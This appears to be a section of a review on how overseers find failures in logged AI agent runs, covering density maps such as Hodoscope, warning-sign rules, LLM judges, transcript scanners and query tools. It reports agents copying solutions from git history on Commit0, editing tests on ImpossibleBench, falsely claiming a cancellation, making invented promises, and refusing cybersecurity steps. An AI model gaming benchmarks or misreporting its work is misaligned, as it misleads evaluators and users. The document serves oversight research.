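The summaries can also hide a failure. Because the summarizer has to leave out folder names, deleting a temporary folder and deleting a customer's folder may both become "delete a directory". The two actions then appear at the same point, and the agent that deletes customers' data looks like all the others.

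### An unknown exploit in Commit0

The best evidence for Hodoscope is a failure it helped people discover. In the benchmark Commit0, an agent receives a real software project with most of the code missing and has to write the missing code. OpenHands, a company that develops coding agents, includes Commit0 in its published ranking of models. When Zhong and colleagues applied Hodoscope to the logs, its map showed an unusual cluster of commands that look up a project's history, most of them from the model MiniMax-M2.5.

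Neubig (2026) explains the cluster in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*. The benchmark's creators had removed the code from the current version of each project but left earlier versions in its git history, the record of every change, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. OpenHands fixed the problem by giving agents only the latest version, and then reran five models.

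| Model | Score before the fix | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of its eight successes and each of the other models lost two. One model could lose two tasks on a second attempt through bad luck, but it is unlikely that all four would. Neubig infers that most of the models had used the history to some degree. The average score had not shown this, because every copied solution counted as a success.

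Hodoscope also found two already known exploits. One was in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, where the model IQuest-Coder-V1 looked up the human fix in the git history. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI deletes all history after the original bug report to prevent this. The other was in ImpossibleBench, where some agents edited the tests. That benchmark includes coding tasks that no agent can solve honestly.

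### How soon the first exploit comes up

To measure how much review time was saved, the developers wrote a rule for each benchmark that marks certain actions as exploits, such as any use of two commands that display git history. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching a marked one. The table gives the average of this count, called the rank to first hit.

| Benchmark | Group under review | Compared with | Actions marked as exploits | Hodoscope | Random order |
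|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14 other models | 163 of 940 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | Runs on impossible tasks | Runs on the original tasks | 297 of 26,375 | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | IQuest-Coder-V1 | 4 other models | 132 of 4,006 | 3 | 29 |

The figures for random order are about as expected. If $K$ of $N$ actions are exploits, the first exploit in a random order appears at position $(N+1)/(K+1)$ on average, which gives 5.7, 88.5 and 30.1. Random sampling does fairly well here because the exploits were common. A single bad action among 26,375 would appear at position 13,188 on average, and none of these tests shows where Hodoscope would rank it.

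The developers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. This table shows the share of the group's text that a reviewer would read before the first hit.

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151% | 0.007% | 0.091% |
| No comparison with other groups | 0.108% | 0.233% | 0.101% |
| Distance on the map only | 1.051% | 0.640% | 0.898% |
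| No summaries | 0.262% | 0.014% | 0.820% |
| Random order | 0.620% | 0.344% | 0.725% |

The method did about as well on Commit0 and SWE-bench without the comparison between groups. It still favored the dense parts of the map, and a model that repeatedly looks up git history produces many nearly identical summaries, which probably form a dense cluster. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where test edits were only 1.1 percent of the actions.

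A security company's experience also suggests that clusters can be informative without a second group to compare with. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that sorts agents' steps into clusters. One cluster consisted of searches that had found nothing, because a faulty search tool reported no matches for valid patterns. The agents tried other approaches and often finished their tasks, so no single run looked like a failure.

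Choosing actions only for their distance from one another did worse than random order on two of the three benchmarks when measured by rank to first hit, and on all three when measured by the amount of text. This method tends to select isolated outliers, and most outliers are harmless. In most of the runs with the least likely sequences of steps in Dar's data, the agent examined test files or templates and correctly dismissed a security warning about them.

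The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the developers knew what the exploits were when they wrote the rules and chose the groups to review. Someone who did not suspect MiniMax-M2.5 might have to read the top action from each of the 15 models before finding the exploit. Random sampling would also take longer if MiniMax-M2.5 had been the only model with marked actions. The first marked action in a random order of all 18,503 actions would then come up at about position 113.

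The count also depends on reviewers recognizing an exploit on sight. Only the developers reviewed the cases. They say they did not tune the method on Commit0 or SWE-bench, but they do not say this about ImpossibleBench, where the advantage was largest. The figures measure the fixed reading order, while *Hodoscope* recommends exploring the interactive map, which its developers find more effective. No one has tested how quickly other people find failures with the map.

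### An exploit that looks like routine work

Displaying git history is an ordinary part of programming. The developers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that did this, taken from an IQuest-Coder-V1 run that had retrieved the correct fix, and asked it to look for suspicious behavior. Claude called the command "a routine investigation step". When the developers explained that some agents use this command to find the solution, Claude immediately flagged it.

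This example covers one action and one model, so it is little evidence of how often judges make this mistake. But it illustrates how comparing models can help. The judge had nothing to suggest that the action was unusual, while a reviewer of the map could see that one model took it far more often than the others and look into why.

*BenchShield* (2026) reports even worse results from a broader test. A language model judged 40 trajectories, some with reward hacking and some without, and was right only 36.4 percent of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. The model saw the task, the trajectory and the outcome, but not the records that show how the run got its score. Human reviewers may need those records too. Someone who finds a strange cluster still has to learn whether the strange action affected the score, which the rerun after the fix showed in Commit0.

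Judges do much better with familiar kinds of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, with only a general instruction to look for cheating, GPT-5.4-mini gave a random cheating run a higher suspicion score than a random honest run 96.7 percent of the time. The developers then added six examples, picked from Hodoscope's clusters in under ten minutes. This raised the figure for an older model, GPT-4o-mini, from 61.9 to 68.4 percent, but lowered it for GPT-5.4-mini to 92.6 percent. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86 percent of the cheating runs without the examples and 58 percent with them. The developers suggest that the examples may have narrowed the model's focus to particular forms of cheating.

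### Failures that every group shares

In *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), the developers explain the assumption behind the method, which is that problems such as reward hacking are unlikely to appear identically in all models. The formula for the density gap shows what happens when they do. Suppose a group has density $f$ at some point on the map, and $m$ of the $G-1$ other groups have the same density there while the rest have none. Then

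$$\Delta = f\left(1 - \frac{m}{G-1}\right).$$

On Commit0, at least four of the other models seem to have used the git history. Even if those four had used it as much as MiniMax-M2.5, the gap would have shrunk only to $1 - 4/14$, or 71 percent, of its size. But with only two groups, such as an old and a new version of the same agent, a failure that is equally common in both has a gap of 0.

Shared failures seem to be common. Dar had four language models judge which of the same 2,737 security warnings were real. All four were wrong about 574 of them, whereas about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one project where the benchmark's answers may be wrong, but without that project the figures were still 309 and 65. A reviewer who looked only at warnings on which the models disagreed would have seen none of these errors.

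The models usually investigated in much the same way, even when they reached opposite verdicts. In one case, two of them read the same three files in the same order, but one concluded that the warning was real and the other that it was a false alarm. A map of actions may not reveal that an agent drew the wrong conclusion from what it found, though it can reveal that the agent looked in an unusual place.

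### Failures that happen only once

A failure that occurs once in a log is a different problem because a single action adds only one mound to its group's density. In the ImpossibleBench runs, that mound would have a weight of 1 in 26,375. If the action lands among ordinary ones, it won't stand out. If it lands in an empty region, its gap is slightly positive, and Hodoscope gives every positive gap a weight of at least 0.1. To be shown next, the action would have to be almost ten times as far from those already chosen as a competing action with a weight of 1. The false tip in Philadelphia could easily have stayed far down such a list, especially if its summary had said only that the agent filled in a form.

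### Choosing what to compare

Groups can differ for reasons unrelated to failure. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that an agent's behavior shifts with the model, the harness and the amount of reasoning it is set to do. If a new version changes all three, a comparison will show that behavior differs but not which change caused the difference.

Differences between tasks can be larger than differences between models. Dar measured how similar two runs were in their mix of actions, on a scale where 1 means the same proportions. Two models examining the same warning scored 0.58 on average, while one model examining two warnings scored 0.29. So if the old version of an agent fixed bugs and the new one migrated databases, the map would mostly show the difference between those tasks. It is safest to compare the two versions on the same tasks.

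The tasks also have to elicit the failure. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, 2026) gave pairs of chatbots the same 1,000 messages from real users and had programs describe how their answers differed. On these messages, two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed mostly in style. For example, the newer version used tables in 13.9 percent of its answers and the older one in 0.7 percent.

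The researchers also tested their two methods on a model trained to give risky financial advice. Both detected the harmful advice, although it affected only 3.4 percent of the answers to a separate set of messages. But both missed the trait in a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. They reported instead that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect of the training. Few of the messages gave the model an occasion to show its assumption about the user, and the model never stated it.

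Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares the internals of two models and looks for features that only one of them has. Its developers present it as a first step toward finding unknown behaviors and say that other methods have to confirm what it finds.

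Overseers with only one agent can compare its runs with its own successes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* did this with 660 customer-service runs, of which 64 had succeeded. A program scored each run by its distance from the typical success. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 78.7 percent of the time when the program measured distance using the model's internal activity, but only 55.1 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, when it used the run's text. In most of these failures, the agent politely gave up, which can read much like a normal conversation. The researchers recommend using such scores to decide which runs people read first.

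This comparison can miss cheating, because runs that passed because the agent edited the tests become part of the standard for normal behavior. Overseers could instead compare the successful runs of one version with those of another, which Hodoscope allows by filtering on the score. If the new version often succeeds by editing tests and the old one did not, the edits will stand out.

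## Ranking logged trajectories by warning signs and automated judges

Overseers who have a large log and nothing to compare it with can still score every trajectory and read the highest-scoring ones first. Scoring takes the least compute when it uses rules that detect signs of trouble, such as error messages or an annoyed customer. A language model can assess each trajectory more thoroughly but takes more compute.

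### Warning signs that need no language model

Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, describe seven signals that a program can detect in an agent's log without calling a language model.

| Group | Signal | What the program detects |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Misalignment | The customer corrects the agent or rephrases a request |
| Interaction | Stagnation | Messages repeat almost word for word, or the conversation runs unusually long |
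| Interaction | Disengagement | The customer asks for a human, reacts very negatively or leaves |
| Interaction | Satisfaction | The customer says thanks or confirms that something worked |
| Execution | Failure | An action achieves nothing, such as a search with no results |
| Execution | Loop | The agent repeats a call, or a cycle of calls, without making progress |
| Environment | Exhaustion | A service is down, a usage limit applies or the model's input is full |

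The program detects most of the interaction signals by matching the customer's messages against lists of phrases, allowing for typos. It also compares the wording of nearby messages, so it can detect when a customer rephrases a request without complaining. It detects the execution signals by classifying the result of each call and searching the sequence of calls for repetition.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a quieter one. The parentheses below name the signal each event triggers. The agent looks up order 4471 instead of 4417 and gets no result (failure). It repeats the call twice (loop). The customer corrects the number (misalignment). The agent finds the order, but the stock service returns a usage-limit error (exhaustion). The agent then sends two nearly identical apologies (stagnation), and the customer asks for a human (disengagement).

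The program combines the interaction and execution signals into a single score that favors trajectories with at least one of them. The keyboard conversation has five of the six signals that count, so it would probably rank near the top. The usage-limit error doesn't count because Chen and colleagues use environment signals only to diagnose technical problems. Satisfaction is one of the six because developers also want to see conversations that went well.

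### A blinded test of the signals

Chen and colleagues tested the method on existing trajectories from tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. They selected 100 trajectories using the signals, 100 at random, and 100 from conversations with at least ten user messages. Three experts labeled all 300 without knowing how each had been selected. They counted a trajectory as useful if it gave a developer enough evidence for at least one plausible idea about improving the agent. The table shows the share that at least two experts considered useful.

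| Trajectories | Signals | Long conversations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 74% | 54% |
| Failed runs | 96% | 84% | 76% |
| Successful runs | 67% | 50% | 41% |
| Retail only | 78% | 66% | 35% |

The signals did better than random selection ($p < 0.001$), but their overall advantage over the length filter, which a developer could write in one line of code, was not significant ($p = 0.232$).

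The length filter did well partly because long conversations often fail. Of the trajectories it selected, 70 percent were failed runs, compared with 52 percent for the signals and 37 percent for random selection. If the other two samples had contained the same share of failures as the random one, the share of useful trajectories would have fallen to 63 percent for the length filter and 78 percent for the signals. Reading a random selection of failed runs also works fairly well, since 76 percent of those were useful, but overseers of a deployed agent often don't know which runs failed.

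The successful runs are the more relevant test for hidden failure modes, because an agent that tampers with its tests appears to succeed. Among these runs, the signals did significantly better than random selection. Chen and colleagues say the useful successes contained subtle problems, such as policy violations and inefficient tool use.

The experts agreed only moderately about which trajectories were useful, with a Gwet's AC1 score of 0.477 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). One expert considered 57 percent of the trajectories useful and another 74 percent. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages, because the same three experts labeled all the samples.

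The useful trajectories may include many examples of the same problem. The experts recorded the main reason each trajectory was useful, and the mix was similar for all three methods, with 57 to 60 percent of the reasons concerning the agent's actions and 38 to 43 percent the conversation. So the signals seem to have found more problems of the same general kinds, but these categories are too broad to show how many distinct failure modes each method revealed.

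### Failures without warning signs

Suppose the agent finds the right order at once, exchanges the keyboard and charges the price difference to a card the customer never approved. Every call succeeds and the customer says thanks. The program detects only satisfaction, so it would select this conversation only as a possible good example, if at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules miss trajectories that read smoothly but are wrong.

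Rules about the required procedure can catch some faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a support desk where the agent must check whether a customer is eligible for a refund before issuing one. He inserted one fault into each copy of a correct run, making 50 faulty runs for each of six fault types. A checker with eight rules caught every refund issued without an eligibility check and every refund of the wrong amount, and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs.

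The same checker missed all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, and all 50 in which the reply contained an invented promise. Mohammadi then added a rule about the sequence of steps, which caught the first fault every time. But when a language model ran the support desk, that rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed. Real agents vary their steps in ways that may be harmless. Somebody also has to anticipate a fault before writing a rule for it.

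### Scoring every trajectory with a judge

An automated judge can assess a trajectory without a separate rule for every fault. It reads each trajectory $\tau$ and gives it a score $s(\tau)$, such as the estimated probability of a failure. Reviewers see only the trajectories with $s(\tau) \ge \theta$, where $\theta$ is a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms.

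Suppose 1 percent of the coding agent's runs are failures. The judge flags 90 percent of the failures (its *sensitivity*) and 5 percent of the sound runs (its *false-alarm rate*). The probability that a flagged run is really a failure is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%.$$

In 10,000 runs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 sound runs. About one in seven of the 585 flagged runs is a failure, compared with one in a hundred in a random sample. A reviewer who reads only the flagged runs will miss the other 10 failures. If only 0.1 percent of runs were failures, fewer than 2 percent of the flagged runs would be failures.

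The 10 missed failures may also have something in common. Suppose 95 of the 100 failures are doctored tests and 5 are deleted files. A judge that catches 90 of the doctored tests and none of the deletions still has a sensitivity of 90 percent. Overseers who read all 585 flagged runs and no others would never find out about the deletions.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate also allow overseers to estimate how often the agent fails. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe the Rogan–Gladen correction, which can be written as

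$$\hat p = \frac{q - a}{h - a},$$

where $q$ is the share of runs flagged, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $h$ the sensitivity. In the example, this gives $(0.0585 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 1$ percent, which is correct. But if the overseers think the false-alarm rate is 4 percent when it is really 5, they will get 2.2 percent, more than double the true rate.

They could easily make this error by reusing figures from an earlier agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so they don't generally carry over to another agent. It recommends having people audit a random sample with known selection probabilities, which also allows weighting the results as described earlier.

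### How often judges are wrong

In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced data scientists checked 1,131 errors that language-model judges had flagged in 225 agent trajectories from tau-bench and DA-Code, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks. *Counsel* reports that the data scientists agreed with the best judge about where an error was roughly 88 percent of the time and with its reasoning 65 percent of the time. Pooling both benchmarks gives slightly lower figures.

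| Judge | Errors flagged | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

These are open models from 2025, so newer judges may do better. The same model was much less reliable when it reasoned less, so a team that saves money on the judge may spend some of it on reviewers' time, since people took 20 to 30 minutes to check one trajectory.

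Qwen3 had the smallest share of false flags but also found the fewest errors. It correctly located and explained 148, compared with 250 for GPT-OSS at high effort. Nobody knows how many errors all the judges missed, because people checked only what the judges had flagged.

High overall agreement can hide disagreement about errors. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a language model labeled the types of error in agent trajectories. The model agreed with the people in 88.0 percent of decisions, and the two people agreed with each other in 86.8 percent. But most of these decisions were that a type of error was absent. The F1 score, which ignores agreement about absent errors and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 between the model and the people and 0.55 between the two people. The model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but in both comparisons there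 was disagreement about many of the errors.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the model flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it received was identical. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

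A useless judge can look excellent if it is measured only by sensitivity. A smaller model in the same experiment flagged 99 percent of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct one.

Even the larger model, which raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if only 1 percent of runs contained a fault, about four in five flagged runs could be false alarms.

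The larger model also did worse on failures that nobody had inserted. When a language model ran the support desk in 60 cases, the rules and an outcome check identified 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The judge that checked each step flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then given an answer that sounded like a resolution.

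A judge can also detect a problem that never reaches a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the automated pass/fail gate flagged none. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of them caused a conversation to fail. The company could have learned about many defects by having somebody read the notes.

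People miss defects too. When two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. A reviewer's verdict is therefore an imperfect standard for measuring an automated judge, and a flagged trajectory that one person dismisses may still contain a failure.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Human overseers can save time by checking only the cases where automated judges disagree or are unsure. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark of agents under attack. In one scenario, an employee asks the agent to send a confidential report outside the company, which requires a manager's approval.

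A program first replays the recorded run and checks whether the agent sent the report, to whom, and whether a valid approval existed at that moment. These facts take precedence over anything the agent wrote. If the agent promised not to share the report but sent it anyway, the run is unsafe.

Language models then answer only the questions that remain, such as whether a refusal was necessary. Each judge must choose from a fixed set of answers and give its confidence between 0 and 1. It must also cite the steps that support its answer, or the program rejects the answer.

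A person reviews the run if any of these conditions holds:

- the judges reach substantially different conclusions;
- a judge's confidence is below a set threshold;
- the program has established what happened but not whether the agent's decision was justified;
- a technical problem may have affected the outcome;
- the evidence supports more than one interpretation.

Suppose the agent refuses to send the report to a contractor who has a company email address. One judge calls the refusal justified with confidence 0.8, and another calls it unnecessary with confidence 0.7. The reviewer receives the disputed part of the conversation, the relevant policy, the tool calls, the system's state before and after, and both verdicts. Reviewing this material takes much less time than reading the whole run, but the verdicts may influence the reviewer. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois,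 Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding a judge's verdicts from people who label trajectories to test that judge.

These rules are good for settling difficult cases, but they never send a person a failure that every judge marks as correct with high confidence. In one of Mohammadi's runs, the agent falsely told a customer that it had canceled a subscription. The judge reviewed every step and rated the run correct with confidence 0.92.

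Asking the same model several times helps only a little. Mohammadi took three answers per run and used the majority verdict, which missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those 42 cases, all three answers were wrong. Flagging a run if at least one answer indicated a fault would have raised the share caught from 16 to 36 percent and false alarms from 1 to 2 percent.

Different judging methods can share mistakes as well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 931 trajectories of agents operating phones and studied what it calls hard-core failures, where at least four of five judging methods gave the wrong verdict. When all five are wrong, they agree, so there is no disagreement to alert a reviewer. The four models that assessed the same security warnings in Dar's data also shared many errors, although judges built on different models might disagree more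 often. Overseers can find some shared errors by having people check a few random runs that all the judges passed.

### Searching a log with a question

A reviewer who already suspects a particular problem can search the log for it. The research organization Transluce introduced Docent, a tool for such searches, in *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of asking whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist. A language model answers this question for each transcript and explains what the agent was trying to do. A second step groups the answers by cause.

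Docent can also produce a report that cites every run behind each claim, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*. This gives the reviewer patterns and examples to check instead of a ranked list. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes an early case in which researchers used Docent to discover that software packages were missing from the environment of the InterCode benchmark. After they added the packages, the agent's success rate rose from 68.6 to 78 percent.

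Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs, checks transcripts using *scanners*, small programs that each look for one thing. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. A scanner can search for fixed phrases or send a question to a language model. For each transcript, a model-based scanner can return a verdict, a category and an explanation that cites particular messages. These citations help people check the results, which matters because Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners sometimes report content that isn't there.

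Dubois and colleagues built a refusal scanner after an agent performed worse than expected on cybersecurity tasks. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had declined some steps as too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. So they had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, avoiding the task without openly refusing, and persistent refusal.

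Here people investigated because the score was low, and they had already seen refusals when they wrote the question. Doctored tests would give no such warning. Anyone who knows about the Philadelphia tip can easily ask whether an agent has ever submitted invented information through a web form, but before the tip somebody would have had to think of this possibility.

A broader question, such as whether the agent cheated, doesn't require reviewers to know how it might have done so. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used language models to search its test transcripts for cheating because it had too many for people to read. This approach depends on the model to recognize cheating, however, and a judge had dismissed the git-history exploit as routine. Transluce offers a way to turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for a judge. This should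 make the verdicts more consistent, but a more precise definition could also exclude forms of cheating nobody has thought of.

Dubois and colleagues suggest giving the scanner an "other" category, with an explanation, for cases that don't fit the definitions. They also recommend checking a sample of the transcripts the scanner did not flag, since these may contain refusals in unfamiliar words or a different failure that nobody had asked about.

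## Letting reviewers ask for trajectories and testing unfamiliar situations

When a reviewer asks a language model whether an agent cheated, the answer depends on what the model counts as cheating. Questions about a driving simulator can be more exact, because a program can compute which lane a car is in and whether another car is ahead of it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) uses such facts to find clips of the agent that match a reviewer's description. A journal paper also called *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) gives a fuller account.

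### How a query becomes a pattern

An expert first chooses a list of *predicates*, facts that are either true or false in each frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". A program then labels each frame of the log with the predicates that are true in it. The reviewer uses drop-down menus to describe how the clip should start and end and, optionally, what should happen in between. For example, they might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and stays behind a car the whole way.

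The system translates this into a formula of *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for describing how things change over a sequence:

$$(\text{lane}_1 \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge X(\text{behind} \; U \; \text{lane}_4).$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $X$ means "in the next frame", and $U$ means "until". So the car is in lane 1 behind another car, and from the next frame on it stays behind a car until it is in lane 4. Here is a log of seven frames to match it against:

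| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind a car | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The program converts the formula into an *automaton*, a machine that reads one frame at a time and tracks how much of the pattern it has seen. It reads forward until a matching clip could end, here at frame 6, then backward until the match is complete, at frame 3. The reviewer sees frames 3 to 6, and the search resumes at frame 7. The program reads each part of the log at most twice, so a log twice as long takes about twice as long to search. In a test of ten queries, the search took 0.19 seconds on average, less than it took to build the automaton or produce the video.

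The menus are a compromise, because many of the queries that people typed themselves in pilot studies were too vague to match against anything. One example, for an agent that plays Frogger, was "The Frog can jump longer." With the menus, 40 people recruited online learned to match queries to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, they chose the right one of four answers about 90 percent of the time. Most of their mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

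A precise query can also filter out failures, so a reviewer looking for them has to leave the clip's ending unspecified. One participant in a later study asked for clips ending in lane 1, partly hoping to see the agent crash on the way. But a car that crashes in lane 2 never reaches lane 1, so its clip doesn't match.

### Finding what triggers a fault

In that later study, Amitai and colleagues used a debugging task to compare ASQ-IT with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks clips by the agent's own Q-values. They built faulty driving agents by joining two policies. The first drives normally until a trigger occurs, and then the second takes over. In one agent, the second policy heads for the top lane. In the other, it tries to hit other cars, and the trigger is being in lane 2 with another car directly below on the screen.

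The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, which returned up to four random matching clips per query and more on request. Five could page through 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that favors variety. Each session took about 45 minutes, with the participant thinking aloud, and had three tasks:

1. Identify the trigger of the top-lane agent from four options.
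2. Watch two clips of the colliding agent, in which both the trigger and the collision behavior appear, and suggest what the trigger might be.
3. Use the system to check these suggestions, and give one final answer.

On the first task, all eight ASQ-IT users worked through the options until they reached the right one, and most found it easy. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and mostly chose the option they had seen most often. The table shows the results for the colliding agent, where an exact answer scores 3 points and a partly correct one scores 1. In the second task, an exact answer listed among several suggestions scores 2.

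| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger in task 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score in task 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Average number of videos watched in task 3 | 30 | 47 |

The HIGHLIGHTS users were ahead at first but finished behind. Three of them had the right answer but replaced it with a more general one that was only partly correct, and they couldn't request the clips that would have shown which was right. Some also complained that the clips showed moments close to a crash but not the events leading up to them, where the trigger would have been.

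One ASQ-IT user used queries to test what made the agent's car lose control. The user suspected either "lane 2 with a car below" or just "a car below". They asked for clips of the first situation and saw the loss of control, then asked for clips with a car below in other lanes and clips of lane 2 by itself. Neither condition alone explained the behavior. A fixed list of clips allows this kind of controlled comparison only by luck.

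The sample is far too small to show that ASQ-IT is better. Amitai and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in success, and Fisher's exact test on the final answers (4 of 8 against 1 of 5) gives $p = 0.56$. The participants also knew that the agent was faulty, and in the second and third tasks they knew what the fault was. The study is therefore about finding the cause of a known failure, and it is still unknown whether queries help people notice a failure.

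### Queries on the logs of language-model agents

A program can find signs of many kinds of behavior in a coding agent's log. For *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 252,557 sessions from a coding agent and a general-purpose assistant. In their method, a developer describes an undesirable behavior in plain language, such as claiming that tests pass without running them. A strong language model then writes a small program, called an *anchor*, that looks for signs of the behavior in tool errors, commands, keywords and the order of events.

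The anchor scans the sessions without calling a model, and a cheaper model reads only the candidates the anchor finds. If this model rejects most of them, the anchor is probably too broad, and the strong model revises it. Of nine behaviors not already in the system's catalog, three needed no revision and five more worked after revision. Pairs of people checked 100 of the resulting examples, and both found the requested behavior in 84 percent of them.

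This way, an expert doesn't have to list predicates in advance, but the behavior must have visible signs. A false claim about tests that doesn't match the anchor never reaches the second model.

A situation that one agent handled badly is also a good place to look for failures in another. Min and colleagues cut each example session just before the bad decision and asked nine other models for the next message or action. On average, only 26.7 percent of the responses were acceptable.

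### Situations that are not in the log

Participants in the ASQ-IT usability study wanted to see how the car would react to obstacles on the road or emergency vehicles. No query can retrieve a clip of a situation that never came up. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, make this point about training runs in general. For example, an agent might always start in the top-left room of a building and learn to walk straight to its goal, without ever passing through the top-right room. Even a perfect selection of clips from its runs would show little about what it would do there.

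Their remedy is to take the agent somewhere new and watch:

1. Run the agent in the training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let a separate *exploration policy* take over for a fixed number of steps and steer toward states the agent rarely visits.
3. Hand control back to the agent for the rest of the run.
4. Show reviewers what it does from there.

A state that the exploration policy has reached is at least possible in the training environment. Placing the agent in an arbitrary state would be simpler, but many such states could never occur, and reviewers would waste time on them.

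If only the starting states differ after deployment, this method can in principle show exactly how the agent will behave, because the same policy produces the same distribution of trajectories from the same states under the same rules. It may also work if the new environment has a small difference that the agent barely registers, such as a missing piece of wall. It can't reach states that are impossible in training, and it is unlikely to help if the rules change everywhere, as they would for a car trained on dry roads and deployed on ice.

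Frost and colleagues tested this in a grid of four connected rooms with an agent trained to succeed from one of them. Participants from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk watched ten clips, then answered ten questions. The clips were random runs, runs containing critical states (those with the lowest entropy), or runs that began where the exploration policy had left the agent. In one task, people saw the agent in a room where it usually fails and were asked which of three continuations showed its real behavior. In the other, they predicted whether it would succeed from a given state.

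| Task | Exploration | Critical states | Random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the real behavior (chance is 33%) | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| Predicting success or failure | 69% | 64% | 63% |

The difference in the first row was statistically significant, with ten people per group, but 36 percent is barely better than guessing. The 4 percent is more striking. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeds, and people who had seen only competent runs had good reason to pick it. The exploration clips seem to have corrected the false belief that the agent always succeeds without teaching people what it actually does.

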